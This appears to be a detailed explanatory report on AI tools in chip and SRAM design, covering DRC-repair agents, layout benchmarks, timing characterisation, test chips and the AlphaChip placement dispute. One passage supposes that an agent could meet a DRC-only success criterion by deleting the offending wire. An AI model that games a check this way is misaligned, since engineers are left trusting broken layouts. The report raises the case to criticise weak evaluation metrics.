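Ho and colleagues tested that situation. They took a chip block that had no violations under an early rule deck for a process below 2 nanometres, ran it through the latest deck and selected 100 of the resulting violations. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4. Each had up to 30 minutes per case and could run both checkers. The researchers counted a case as solved only if the violation was gone, no new ones had appeared in the area and the layout passed LVS.

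The researchers also trained a smaller model to diagnose violations from images. Because finished layouts contain few errors to learn from, they used a language model to generate error-prone layouts and a commercial checker to label them. The resulting model gave the agents a likely cause and three possible repairs.

| Violation | Cases | Claude Code | Claude Code with diagnosis | Codex | Codex with diagnosis |
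|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | 39 | 11 | 32 | 33 | 39 |
| Width | 27 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 27 |
| Spacing | 21 | 20 | 21 | 18 | 21 |
| Colour spacing | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Area | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Total solved | 100 | 63 | 88 | 85 | 97 |

On layers that need more than one mask, a shape's "colour" is the mask that prints it. All three cases that Codex failed even with the diagnosis were colour violations. Repairing one can cause other violations, and clearing those may require rerouting wires outside the small region that the agent could edit.

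These are high success rates on a very advanced process, and the unaided Codex already solved 85 cases. The diagnosis helped most with enclosure rules. However, the researchers trained the diagnostic model on one process's rules, so another node might need new training data. That would lose part of the advantage of an agent that can read the manual. Ho and colleagues also ran each agent only once per case, and the cases involved wires between logic cells, not memory.

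An agent that can fix single violations may not succeed on a whole block. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which agents did well on small, structured cases and much worse as designs grew and rules interacted. *EvoDRC* (2026) also describes a large gap between artificial exercises on single rules and practical repairs that take several steps. Results also depend on how researchers define success. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, a run succeeds when the final layout has no DRC violations. By that measure alone, an agent could succeed by deleting the offending wire, an error that an LVS check would catch.

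### The agent from Siemens and TSMC

TSMC has worked on this step with Siemens, whose Calibre software is a widely used layout checker. In September 2025, Siemens (2025) announced that the two companies had evaluated Calibre Vision AI, which sorts violations and ranks them for an engineer to fix. In April 2026, Siemens (2026) described joint work on automating several steps of rule checking in custom circuit design, where engineers place individual transistors.

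The repair agent followed in September 2026. Evertiq's *Siemens, TSMC advance AI-powered chip design automation* (2026) reports that the agent fixes DRC violations in digital and custom designs. It runs on Calibre and connects to Aprisa, which places and wires logic cells, and to Solido, a family of tools for custom circuits.

The custom side is the relevant one for SRAM. Siemens lists memory among the circuits that engineers can verify with Solido's simulators, so the agent could plausibly work on sense amplifiers and wordline drivers. But the announcement doesn't mention memory, and it gives no success rate, time saved or number of violations fixed. Siemens said the 2025 evaluation showed "clear enhancements in debugging efficiency", but the announcement gives no figure for that either. TSMC evidently takes automatic repair seriously, and four days after the Evertiq article, Design & Reuse's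 *Inside TSMC’s Evolving Design Ecosystem* introduced the foundry's AI Design Kit for agents. Still, it isn't clear from the announcements how much of Chang's doubling, if any, comes from this step.

### Moving a layout to the next node

Much of the work on a new node consists of redrawing circuits that already exist on the old one. Engineers can't simply scale the old drawing, because the rules, wiring layers and transistors all change by different amounts. A typical migration has four steps:

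1. Replace each transistor in the old schematic with its nearest equivalent in the new process.
2. Adjust the sizes until simulations meet the targets again.
3. Arrange the new transistors in the old relative positions, keeping matched pairs together and symmetrical halves symmetrical.
4. Redraw the wires under the new rules, then check, extract and simulate the layout.

Software can reuse much of the earlier engineers' judgement here, especially in the third step. The 2024 survey *The Dawn of AI-Native EDA* cites earlier use of machine learning to adapt standard-cell layouts to another node's rules.

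Cadence (2026), another supplier of design software, announced in April that it had added AI agents to its custom design tools for TSMC processes, including a flow for moving analog designs from N2 to A14. Nenni, reporting a talk by TSMC vice president L.C. Lu, also mentions using AI to move analog and radio circuits between nodes.

Parts of an SRAM resemble the circuits Cadence built this flow for. A sense amplifier has matched halves whose arrangement is worth keeping, and write drivers, level shifters and timing circuits also have structures that a team could carry over. The bitcell is a poor candidate because the foundry develops a new one with each process. The new bitcell also makes the other circuits harder to migrate. If it is 8% narrower and the migrated sense amplifier is only 4% narrower, the amplifier no longer fits its columns. A flow for memory would have to treat the new cell's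 pitch as a fixed limit from the start.

Neither Cadence nor Nenni reports that anyone has migrated a memory this way, and Cadence gives no results for analog circuits. When Wang and colleagues moved the OpenRAM compiler to TSMC's 40-nanometre process, they still had to draw the basic cells by hand.

### Agents that draw whole circuits

If there is no old layout to adapt, an agent can try to draw one from the schematic. *ICLayout-Bench* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is the most demanding test of this. It contains 165 circuits on processes from 3 to 180 nanometres and reports results for seven language models on 40 of them, at various levels of reasoning effort. An agent receives a circuit with fixed transistor sizes and has between one and 12 hours, depending on the circuit, to draw a layout. It can run the checks and simulations as it works.

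A separate program then repeats the checks on the submitted layout. It runs the DRC and LVS, extracts the resistance and capacitance of the wires, and simulates the result. The score is

S = 100 × G × c₁^w₁ × c₂^w₂ × …

where G is 1 if the layout passes every required check and 0 if it fails any. Each c measures how close the layout comes to one target, such as area or delay, and can't exceed 1. The weights w add up to 1. If a layout is 20% larger than its target, area has a weight of 0.25 and everything else is perfect, the score is 100 × (1/1.2)^0.25, or about 95.5.

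On the 21 public circuits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 80.3. On 19 private circuits from designs already sent to manufacture, GPT-6.1 Sol led with 67.0, at a model cost of about $7 per circuit. The weakest configurations averaged 4.2 on the public circuits and 1.4 on the private ones. A success rate can't be read from these averages, because an 80 could come from many imperfect layouts or from a few complete failures among excellent ones. The benchmark has no scores for human engineers.

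Only two of the 40 circuits were memory circuits, too few for a useful success rate, and both used processes of 45 nanometres or older. Only one of the 40 used a 3-nanometre process. The results are good evidence that agents can draw small custom circuits, and most of the parts around an SRAM array are circuits of this kind. But the results don't show that an agent can fit those parts to a bitcell's pitch on N2 or A16.

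A layout that passes DRC can still fail a later step, as happened with one amplifier. Seven models each had an hour to draw it at high reasoning effort. Five produced layouts that passed every check, with scores from 69.9 to 95.5. One model's layout failed both DRC and LVS. GPT-6 Luna's layout passed both but failed at extraction, so it scored zero. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest. GPT-6 Astra's layout was 6% smaller, but both met the area target and Sol's had better electrical performance.

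An agent that checks only for rule violations would have no basis for choosing among these layouts. GPT-6.1 Terra also had simulation results, so it could weigh electrical noise against area. In one attempt, it added connections to the silicon under the transistors, which cut the worst disturbance from one noise source from 1.31 millivolts to 0.037. This initially made the layout 6% larger, but the agent then compacted it to below its earlier size.

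The number of sense amplifier copies that would fail because of mismatched transistors matters greatly in memory, but Li and colleagues note that their simulated noise tests don't estimate it. An amplifier could pass DRC and LVS, meet its speed target in simulation, and still read the wrong bit on some chips because one of its halves is stronger than the other.

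## Producing timing and power models and checking them on test chips

A large chip has billions of transistors, far too many to simulate in SPICE, so the memory team summarises each macro in a few files that chip designers use instead of simulating its transistors. Characterisation is the work of measuring a macro in simulation and filling in its timing and power figures. It takes so many simulations that memory teams were looking for ways to avoid most of them long before they used AI.

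### What the chip designer receives

The designer needs three descriptions of a macro. A behavioural model, usually in the hardware language Verilog, imitates what the memory does so that software can test the logic of the whole chip. An outline gives the macro's width and height, the position of its pins and the areas that other wires must avoid. A separate file in the Liberty text format holds the timing and power figures for each corner.

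A Liberty file has to define how its values are measured before it lists them. For example, a file for a memory macro in the public repository of FOSS EDA Tools begins with the units and the corner, which is 1.8 volts and 25 °C. It defines delay as the time from when the input crosses 50% of its voltage range to when the output does. Transition time, or how long a signal takes to switch, is measured between 20% and 80% of the range.

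A memory's timing figures include the delay from the clock edge to the data output and the setup and hold times of each input. Setup time is how long an address or data signal must be steady before the clock edge, and hold time is how long it must stay steady afterwards. Its power figures cover the energy of each read and write and the leakage when the memory is idle.

A single delay per macro wouldn't be enough, because a slow clock edge or a heavy load on the output makes the memory slower. *Learning Library Cell Representations in Vector Space* (2025) describes the usual solution, a table of delays for different input transition times and output capacitances. Here is part of an invented table for the delay from clock to output:

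| Clock transition time | 5 fF load | 10 fF load | 20 fF load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ps | 200 ps | 206 ps | 218 ps |
| 40 ps | 204 ps | 210 ps | 222 ps |
| 80 ps | 212 ps | 218 ps | 231 ps |

Suppose the clock takes 50 picoseconds (ps) to switch and the load is 14 femtofarads (fF). The timing tool first interpolates between the 10 fF and 20 fF entries in the two nearest rows. A load of 14 fF is 40% of the way from 10 to 20, so the 40 ps row gives 210 + 0.4 × 12 = 214.8 ps and the 80 ps row gives 218 + 0.4 × 13 = 223.2 ps. The tool then interpolates between these two results. A transition time of 50 ps is a quarter of the way from 40 to 80, so the final delay is 214.8 + 0.25 × 8.4 = 216.9 ps. The tool adds this to the delays of the logic and wires that follow and checks that the total fits in a clock cycle.

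### Counting the simulations

Real tables often have seven rows and seven columns. If a compiler offers 2,000 macro sizes and the team covers 20 corners and 10 timing paths per macro, the number of values is

2,000 × 20 × 10 × 49 = 19.6 million

Setup and hold times require even more simulations, because the simulator has to search for each one. *SetupKit* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this works for a flip-flop. If the data changes well before the clock edge, the delay from clock to output is constant. As the change moves closer to the edge, the delay rises sharply, and eventually the circuit captures the wrong value. Characterisation tools typically define the setup time as the shortest time between the data change and the clock edge that keeps the delay below 110% of normal.

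The standard search is bisection. The software starts with one time that works and one that fails, simulates the midpoint, and keeps the half that contains the boundary. Narrowing a 160 ps interval to 0.01 ps takes 14 simulations, and Zhou, Wang and colleagues put the usual number at 15 to 20. If four of the ten paths in the example need 15 simulations per value, the total rises from 19.6 million simulations to 129 million. At one minute each, they would occupy 10,000 processor cores for nine days, and they might have to be repeated after each revision.

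### Shortcuts that memory teams already use

Compilers generally avoid simulating every macro. According to Cadence's *Addressing Memory Characterization Capacity and Throughput Requirements with Dynamic Partitioning*, they simulate a small sample, fit polynomial equations to the results and calculate the rest. A simple equation for delay might be

t = a + b × rows + c × rows² + d × columns

with a squared term for the bitline's wire delay. Cadence calls the accuracy of such models poor. To be safe, compilers add margins, which can make the chip larger and increase its power use. Cadence sells software for characterising macros individually, so it has an interest in this criticism, but the trade-off between accuracy and margin is real.

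Another shortcut is to simulate less of the circuit. Cadence's software runs the whole macro once in a fast, less accurate simulator to find which transistors take part in an operation, then simulates only those in SPICE. In a 524,288-bit memory with 3.3 million transistors, a typical portion simulated in SPICE had 1,420. Cadence reports delay errors of 1.2%, compared with 4.5% for the fast simulator alone. It also reports 10 to 67 times less processor time.

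Teams also limit which cells they simulate, often to those on the nearest and farthest wordlines. In an account of memory design at Intel, Synopsys counts 512 wordlines, 136 bitlines and two polarities, or about 139,000 combinations for a single check on one macro. Intel instead used Synopsys software for static timing analysis, which adds up delays along every path without simulating particular inputs. The analysis found the worst case at a wordline between the nearest and farthest, early enough to correct the layout.

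Cadence, which sells a competing tool, calls a memory array "arguably the worst application" for static timing analysis, partly because the method reports many problems that aren't real. Intel's experience suggests that static analysis is useful for finding suspicious paths even if SPICE then has to confirm them.

### Predicting tables from a simulated sample

A learned model does the same job as the fitted polynomial, but it can represent more complicated relationships and take more inputs. In *Statistical Modeling of SRAMs*, Nichols (2022) added such models to the OpenRAM compiler. Their inputs were the number of words, the word length, the column multiplexer setting, the division of the array, the process, voltage and temperature, the input transition time and the output load. The training set came from SPICE simulations of 79 memories, 70 of them chosen at random.

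To test the model, Nichols left out one of the 70 random memories at a time and predicted its delays from the others. Linear regression had an average error of 7.3% and a worst error of 24.8%. Accuracy improved little after about 58 random memories. Simulating the whole training set took about 65 hours of computing time, including 13.7 hours for a single memory. The memories were small, with at most 1,024 words of 32 bits, and the simulations left out the resistance and capacitance of the wires.

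A neural network can also imitate an existing compiler. *Predicting Memory Compiler Performance Outputs using Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2020) describes one built because some compiler runs took more than 30 minutes. Its predictions differed from the compiler's output by less than 3% on average, but the network also learns any errors in the compiler's equations.

Random samples waste simulations on conditions that the model could already predict. Active learning reduces this waste by repeatedly simulating and retraining, as the Bayesian search for transistor sizes does. That search needs a surrogate that is accurate only near the best designs, but a Liberty file has to be accurate everywhere, so active learning simulates the values whose predictions are most uncertain. It stops when the largest uncertainty is below a chosen limit or the simulation budget runs out.

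Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cell Library Characterization for Composite Current Source Models*, used this method with Gaussian processes. Their models predict the output current of a logic cell over time, which a timing tool can use to calculate the shape of the signal as well as its delay. They score each unsimulated case by

A ≈ Σ (∂L/∂vⱼ)² × Var(vⱼ)

where each v is a predicted time or current, Var(v) is its uncertainty and L is the error in the resulting voltage curve. An uncertain prediction therefore gets a high score only if it would noticeably change the voltage. After each round, the software simulates the 1% of cases with the highest scores.

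### Results on cell libraries and claims about memories

Most of the 2025 and 2026 results that include both errors and run times seem to be for logic cell libraries, which are easier to model than memories because each cell has only a few transistors.

Bai and colleagues tested their method on 57 cells in TSMC's 22-nanometre process. The average delay error was 2.05 ps, or 2.27%, with 27% of the usual simulations. Their abstract also gives the run time as 27% of the usual, but the average is 44% when training is included. For inverters, the method saved only about a tenth of the time, because each simulation takes about 17 milliseconds and training used up most of the time saved. In a memory, where one simulation can take minutes, training would matter much less.

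The test was also fairly easy, because its nine corners covered only 0.80 to 0.88 volts and 0 to 25 °C. Zhou, Wang and colleagues also used TSMC's 22-nanometre cells, but covered 0.72 to 0.99 volts and −40 to 125 °C.

In a more limited use of machine learning, a Gaussian process predicts where each setup time will lie, and its uncertainty sets the first step of the search. The software then finds the actual value by simulation, so a bad prediction adds runs but doesn't end up in the Liberty file. For one flip-flop, with 160,000 combinations of corner and random variation, this reduced the average search from 14.2 simulations to 6.7.

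In a larger test of four million values, processor time fell from 720 days to 290. Learning alone made the calculation 1.5 times faster, an improved search method alone made it 1.3 times faster, and the two together made it 2.4 times faster. Zhou, Wang and colleagues say that using predictions as final results creates "unacceptable accuracy risks" for libraries that designers use in their last checks before manufacture.

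*NN-Based Transistor Modeling for Ultra-Fast SPICE Simulation and Standard Cell Library Characterization* (Novkin and Amrouch, 2026) speeds up the simulator itself by replacing the standard transistor equations with small neural networks for a 3-nanometre nanosheet process. Characterising 71 cells took seven minutes instead of 55, with an average delay error of 0.06%.

Much of that saving came from compiling the code. The simulator recompiled the transistor model for each of 1,701 circuits, and the networks need far less code than the equations. A memory team that simulates fewer, larger circuits would benefit more from the faster calculation. On a divider with 5,270 transistors, the more accurate network was 2.4 times faster. The networks take only the gate and drain voltages as inputs, so covering 20 corners would require more networks or more inputs.

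Wang, Ma and colleagues' TabPFN surrogate for SRAM had errors of several percent, which are small enough for choosing a design to simulate but too large for a final Liberty file.

Software suppliers make larger claims. Siemens describes a tool that learns from the Liberty files of fully simulated corners and generates files for other corners, for both memories and logic cells. In another paper, Siemens says this saved Hewlett Packard Enterprise weeks on its 7-nanometre memories and cells. On Design & Reuse, the memory supplier Spectral says it trained a model on more than 50 designs to predict the timing, leakage and power of SRAMs across a compiler's range.

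Siemens' *Library characterization takes too long* (2026) advertises a newer product with seven times the throughput and "no approximations". On the same page, an engineer at the foundry GlobalFoundries reports a 20 to 30% speed-up in the company's own work. Both figures could be true if Siemens accelerated steps that take up only about a quarter of GlobalFoundries' process, or if the foundry already had good shortcuts. GlobalFoundries' figure is probably the better guide to what a team with an established process would gain.

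### OpenACM, an open flow from memory to chip

OpenACM, the compiler from Zhou, Ma and colleagues, builds units for AI chips that pair an SRAM with a multiplier. The user chooses the number of rows and columns, the word width and the multiplier type. OpenACM then simulates the memory with random transistor variation and writes a behavioural model, an outline and a Liberty file.

It also generates the multiplier and control logic, along with scripts for the free chip-design software OpenROAD. OpenROAD places and wires this logic around the memory's outline, and a separate timing tool reads the Liberty file and checks the complete unit. In the version with a 64 × 32 memory and an exact multiplier, the SRAM took up 83% of the area.

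OpenACM treats the memory as a black box with an outline but no layout, so a user can study the design's speed and area but can't send it to a factory. The OpenGCRAM compiler from Wang, Yan and colleagues produces checked SRAM layouts along with the Verilog, Liberty and outline files, though its process file is confidential. Neither tool uses a learned model to fill in the timing and power tables.

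Black-box memories are common in open chip design. *HighTide* (2026), a collection of test designs, uses them because free compilers don't cover all the memory sizes its designs need. Black boxes make power estimates less accurate, especially when a design is mostly memory.

### Why a small average error can still break a chip

If a Liberty file gives the hold time of an address input as 12 ps when it is really 20 ps, the timing tool will accept a design in which the address stays steady for only 15 ps after the clock edge. In the finished chip, the address changes 5 ps too early and the memory may read the wrong word. Slowing the clock can fix a setup problem but not this one, because the clock edge that starts the read also triggers the change to the next address.

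An average hides such errors. If a model predicts 10,000 hold times with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 2 ps, its average absolute error is only 1.6 ps. Yet even if the team adds 5 ps to every value, about 62 will still be too short. A margin of 7.4 ps reduces the expected number to one, but real errors often have longer tails than a normal curve.

Large margins slow a memory down. Adding 20 ps to the read delay of a memory with a 270 ps clock cycle would reduce its speed from 3.7 to about 3.45 GHz if the read limits the cycle. Overestimating the delay can also hide a hold-time violation, in which data reaches the next flip-flop too early.

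Checking only complete circuits can miss large errors in a cell library. With Novkin and Amrouch's smaller network and less precise simulator settings, some cell delays were wrong by more than 100%. But when they used the same library to calculate the delays of 12 complete circuits, every result was within 1% of the reference. Semiconductor Engineering's *Addressing Library Characterization And Verification Challenges Using ML* warns that undetected errors in Liberty files can cause failures in finished chips.

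Holding back whole corners and macros from training is a better test than holding back random table entries, which are too easy to predict because their neighbours are in the training data. The team should also check the largest error in the dangerous direction, not just the average error size. Some mistakes are visible without another simulation. For example, delay should normally rise with load, so a dip in the middle of a row is suspicious.

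The team can then run full simulations of the macros where a mistake would do the most harm, such as the largest, the fastest, and those that customers use in their slowest paths. These simulations have to cover more than the nearest and farthest wordlines, or the reference may miss the worst case, as it would have at Intel.

### What engineers measure on a test chip

All of these checks compare one calculation with another. SPICE is only as accurate as its transistor models, which engineers fit to measurements of earlier wafers. On a new node, the factory may have changed the process since then. Measuring a test chip shows whether the models still match the process.

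A team can't manufacture all 2,000 sizes, so it chooses a sample that covers short and long bitlines and narrow and wide macros. A figure from the VLSI Symposium (2026) shows one of TSMC's 2-nanometre test chips with a test unit for a compiler whose memories also perform calculations.

The basic test writes a pattern to the memory and reads it back. Engineers repeat it over a grid of voltages and clock speeds, at several temperatures, and mark each point as a pass or a failure. The grid shows the highest speed at each voltage and the lowest voltage at which the memory works. Engineers also measure leakage and the energy of reads and writes. Read delay is harder to measure because the signal can take longer to reach the test equipment than the read itself takes, so designers often put a timing circuit on the chip.

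The addresses of failing bits help engineers locate the cause. Scattered single bits suggest mismatched transistors, while a failed column suggests a broken bitline or a bad sense amplifier. This is one reason foundries use SRAM to check a new process. In the VLSI Symposium programme, Shawn Blanton of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that repetitive blocks such as SRAM have historically given early warning of problems.

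Blanton added that the main difficulty has moved to logic. Software that places and wires logic creates patterns that engineers can't predict, and faults in those patterns are harder to locate. An SRAM repeats a small number of patterns millions of times, so testing one can't reveal faults that occur only in other patterns. A good SRAM result is therefore strong evidence about the memory but weaker evidence about the rest of the chip.

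### Correcting the models, and the time it takes

A difference between measurement and simulation doesn't immediately show which model is wrong. Suppose SPICE predicts a read delay of 210 ps for a macro with 256 rows, and the chip takes 225 ps. Simple test circuits on the same wafer show that its transistors are 4% slower than typical, which would explain about 8 ps of the 15 ps difference. The other 7 ps must have another cause.

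Engineers can look for the cause of the extra delay by comparing macros of different lengths. If the extra delay is the same in all of them, the control circuit is a likely cause. If it comes from bitline resistance, it should grow with the square of the length, to about 28 ps for 512 rows. In that case, multiplying every predicted delay by 1.03 would correct the prediction for the 256-row macro but still underestimate the delay of the longer one. The team instead needs to correct the wire model, simulate the sample again and retrain any learned model that used the old results. A learned model could also be trained directly on the difference between simulation and silicon, but a test chip provides far fewer examples than a simulator.

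Nichols considers measuring silicon the most accurate form of characterisation, but too slow and costly to use alone. If a factory completed ten process steps a day, the 1,000 steps for an advanced chip would take 100 days, before packaging and measurement. Neither faster characterisation nor better predictions shorten the wait for the first test chip, but better predictions can avoid the need for a second by revealing a fault before manufacture.

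Some companies hope to replace more physical tests with simulated manufacturing. The symposium's manufacturing workshop, organised by Joseph Ervin of the equipment maker Lam Research, described testing on wafers as slow and costly and proposed virtual experiments to reduce it. Those simulations also need measurements from real wafers to confirm their accuracy. A foundry can give customers preliminary Liberty files so they can start designing before the measured corrections arrive, but the customers then have to recheck their timing.

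## Placing memory blocks in an ASIC

Once a chip designer has the outline and timing files for each macro, they decide where to place the macros, a step called floorplanning. The company that orders the ASIC, or a design firm it hires, usually does this rather than the foundry's memory team. Faster floorplanning could bring a chip to market sooner, but it wouldn't count towards the "IP development productivity" in Chang's abstract. It is still relevant here because Google's claim to have automated floorplanning with AI led to the longest dispute in the field.

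### Why positions matter

Designers use many small macros partly because an ordinary macro reads only one word per clock cycle. With 32-bit words and a 1 GHz clock, that is 4 gigabytes per second, so an accelerator that needs a terabyte per second must read from 250 macros at once. Small macros also have shorter bitlines and can sit next to the logic that uses them. A version of the Ariane processor has 133 macros, and a section of the many-core chip MemPool has 324. Both are public designs that researchers often use for tests.

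Designers normally place the macros first because they are large and rigid. Software then fits the standard cells, often millions of them, into the remaining space and connects everything. Poorly placed macros therefore affect all the later work.

Signals take longer to travel through longer wires. As a round figure, a long wire adds 150 picoseconds of delay per millimetre, including the gates that boost the signal. At 1 GHz, a clock cycle lasts 1,000 picoseconds. If the memory's Liberty file lists a read delay of 217 picoseconds, the logic takes 500 and the receiving flip-flop has a setup time of 30, then 253 picoseconds remain for the wires, enough for about 1.7 millimetres. Longer wires also use more energy, because they have more capacitance to charge.

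Wires also need space. A macro uses the lower metal layers for its own wiring, so other wires have to go around it or use the layers above. Suppose two macros have a 10-micrometre channel between them, with one layer available for wires running along it. If there is room for a wire every 40 nanometres, the channel can hold 250 wires. If each macro has 150 pins facing the channel and all their wires must run along it, 50 of the 300 wires won't fit, a problem engineers call congestion.

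To place macros by hand, an engineer starts with a diagram of how data moves through the design and groups the macros that serve the same logic. Most of them go along the edges with their pins facing inwards, which leaves one large area for logic in the middle. The engineer leaves channels for wires and flips some macros to bring their pins closer to what they connect to. Macros usually can't be rotated by 90 degrees on advanced nodes because all the transistor gates must run in the same direction. Software then places the logic roughly and estimates congestion and timing, and the engineer moves the macros and tries again.

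There are too many possible arrangements to try them all. Even on a coarse grid of 30 × 30 positions, 100 different macros can be arranged in about 10²⁹³ ways, ignoring overlaps.

### The cost function

Software needs a single number for comparing placements. A common choice is

cost = W + λC + γD

where W is wire length, C is congestion and D is density, or how full the most crowded areas are. The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density matter. All three quantities are estimates, because calculating the real wiring for every candidate would take too long.

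The software usually estimates a signal's wire length by the half-perimeter, which is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle around all the pins the signal connects. For example, a square block might have sides of 1,000 micrometres, a group of logic at its centre (500, 500) and an input port at (500, 0). Two macros, A and B, each have 64 signals to the logic. Another 16 signals each connect A, B and the port.

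In the first placement, A is at (400, 600) and B is at (600, 600). Each signal between a macro and the logic has a half-perimeter of 100 + 100 = 200 micrometres, and each three-way signal has a half-perimeter of 200 + 600 = 800 micrometres. The total is 128 × 200 + 16 × 800 = 38,400 micrometres.

The second placement moves the macros apart, to (200, 600) and (800, 600), which raises the total to 128 × 400 + 16 × 1,200 = 70,400. Dividing each total by the number of signals and by the block's width plus height gives the values of W below. The congestion and density figures are invented. A congestion of 1.2 means the fullest area needs 20% more wires than it has room for.

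| | Macros close together | Macros apart |
|---|---|---|
| Wire length, W | 0.133 | 0.244 |
| Congestion, C | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Density, D | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cost with λ = γ = 0.5 | 1.183 | 0.844 |
| Cost with λ = γ = 0.05 | 0.238 | 0.304 |

With weights of 0.5, the software ranks the second placement higher. If both weights fall below about 0.12, it ranks the first higher, even though some wires would need detours. The formula also has no term for timing, so a placement can score well and still put one critical macro too far from its logic.

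### Placement by reinforcement learning

Older placement programs use simulated annealing, as NVCell does for transistors, or treat the wires as springs that pull connected parts together. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, instead trained a neural network to place the macros one at a time. Google later named the method AlphaChip. It works as follows:

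1. The software combines the standard cells into clusters, divides the block into a grid and sorts the macros, largest first.
2. The state, which is what the network receives at each step, consists of the list of connections, the positions of the macros already placed and the identity of the next one.
3. A graph network turns the connections into numbers. Each macro or cluster starts with a list of numbers for properties such as its size. The network computes a new list for each connection from the two parts it joins, then updates each part with the average over its connections. After several rounds, a macro's numbers also reflect the parts around it in the circuit.
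4. The action is the choice of a grid cell for the next macro. A second part of the network, built from deconvolution layers that expand a short list of numbers into a map, gives every grid cell a probability. The software rules out cells where the macro doesn't fit and picks one of the rest.
5. When all the macros have positions, a spring-based method places the clusters.
6. The reward is the negative of the cost. Every action before the last earns zero.
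7. The software adjusts the network to make the choices in better-than-expected placements more likely, and repeats the process thousands of times.

The network also predicts the final reward, and a placement is "better than expected" when its actual reward is higher than that prediction. If the prediction is −1.0, a reward of −0.844 makes the choices that led to it more likely, while a reward of −1.183 makes them less likely. Because one reward covers the whole sequence, the software needs many attempts to find out which of 100 positions was bad.

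Annealing starts from scratch on every chip. A learned method is attractive because its network can train on earlier chips and then need only a few hours of extra training on a new one.

### The AlphaChip dispute

Google's paper appeared in *Nature* in June 2021. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained the network on blocks of Google's AI accelerator, the TPU, and tested it on five blocks. They reported that it produced floorplans in less than six hours, while human engineers needed months, and that its floorplans were as good as or better than the engineers' in power, performance and area. Google used the method for its next TPU.

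Outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison because the TPU blocks were confidential. Google released much of the code in early 2022, but not the pretrained network. That year, another group that included Satrajit Chatterjee and others at Google circulated *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, in which simulated annealing did better than the learned method.

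*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, reported the first large outside test of Google's method in 2023. The team rebuilt the missing parts of Google's code and ran it on public circuits, including Ariane and MemPool. Annealing usually scored better than Google's method on Google's own formula for rating placements. Once the software had wired the chip, a commercial placer from Cadence and human experts also generally did better than Google's method. The formula's score was a poor guide to final timing and power, and Google's code benefited from starting positions supplied by a commercial tool. Andrew Kahng had written a favourable commentary for *Nature* in 2021 and withdrew it in 2023.

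Igor Markov, a specialist in placement algorithms, argued in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) that the *Nature* paper left out information needed to reproduce it, used weak comparisons and did not support its main claims.

*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it looked into the criticism. A year later it removed the warning and published an addendum, and Google released a pretrained network. Google also announced that its engineers had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPU. In the latest, Trillium, AlphaChip placed 25 blocks, and the wires were 6.2% shorter on average than in the human team's versions.

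In November 2024, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied to the critics in *That Chip Has Sailed*. Their main objection was that Cheng and colleagues hadn't pretrained the network, so it couldn't learn from earlier chips. They also pointed out that the test used 26 processes instead of 512 to generate training attempts and eight graphics processors instead of 16, that training stopped too early, and that the circuits used old manufacturing processes.

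These are serious objections, but Google had already weakened the first one by reporting, on its web page for the code, that training from scratch on Ariane gave results comparable to or better than those of the pretrained network in the paper. The 2023 test is therefore good evidence against the method as Google first released it, and weaker evidence against the version that Google used on TPUs. Google's placements were good enough to manufacture and had shorter wires than the human team's, but neither fact shows that current commercial placement software would have done worse on the same blocks.

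The dispute is still open in 2026. Cheng's group has published an updated assessment with a stronger annealing program and remains critical. There seems to be no test that both sides accept. Such a test would need modern public circuits, full pretraining, equal computing time and a comparison of finished wiring. Both sides also have commercial ties. Goldie and Mirhoseini have founded Ricursive Intelligence, which develops AI for chip design. When the reply appeared, Markov was working for Synopsys, which sells competing placement software.

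### MediaTek's floorplans

In its 2024 announcement, Google said that MediaTek had extended AlphaChip's approach. Tai-Lai Tung's lecture, in the same course as Chang's, fits that account. According to the VLSI Symposium programme, MediaTek combines reinforcement learning, graph neural networks and deconvolution, the main components of Google's method. Its software chooses each block's aspect ratio (its width relative to its height) as well as its position. A block of logic can often be made longer or squarer, but a memory macro is limited to the shapes that its compiler offers.

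Tung wrote that MediaTek began with floorplanning because it took a lot of manual effort and many attempts, and because quality was hard to guarantee. The programme lists data requirements, training and integration with existing software among the lecture's subjects, so MediaTek evidently regards these as practical obstacles.

The claim that high-quality floorplans take hours rather than days is given without the number of chips tested, a measure of quality or a comparison with commercial software. It is also unclear whether the hours include training. Researchers from MediaTek and elsewhere had published some earlier results in *Flexible Chip Placement via Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained one network to handle many weightings of the placement goals, so that an engineer could ask for shorter wires or less congestion without retraining it. That would help with the problem in the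 worked example, where the better placement depends on the weighting, but it doesn't confirm the time saving.

### TSMC's AI Design Kit

Foundries give chip designers a process design kit, which contains the transistor models, layer definitions and rule decks for a node. Placement software also needs scripts that set the order of the steps, the spacing around macros, the power grid and hundreds of tool options. Writing these scripts can take weeks, according to *Comment TSMC compte utiliser des agents IA pour concevoir plus vite* (Guyot, 2026). Much of the knowledge needed to write them comes from manuals and the foundry's support engineers.

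The AI Design Kit is TSMC's attempt to give agents that knowledge. Faisal (2026) gives the fullest public account in *TSMC Unveils an AI Design Kit That Lets AI Agents Design Chips*, published on a small Pakistani news site. The kit supplements the ordinary design kit, which designers still need, with technical information about the process, implementation guidelines and recommended methods. The first node it supports is A14, the generation after N2 and A16.

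TSMC demonstrated the kit at its European design workshop in Munich. An engineer gives a plain-language request to an agent from a software supplier, such as Cadence's InnoStack or Synopsys's Implementation Agent. Using a language model and TSMC's kit, the agent produces a reference flow (the scripts and settings that run the design software) for automatic placement and routing on A14. TSMC therefore showed an agent setting up chip-layout software, which is a narrower task than designing a chip.

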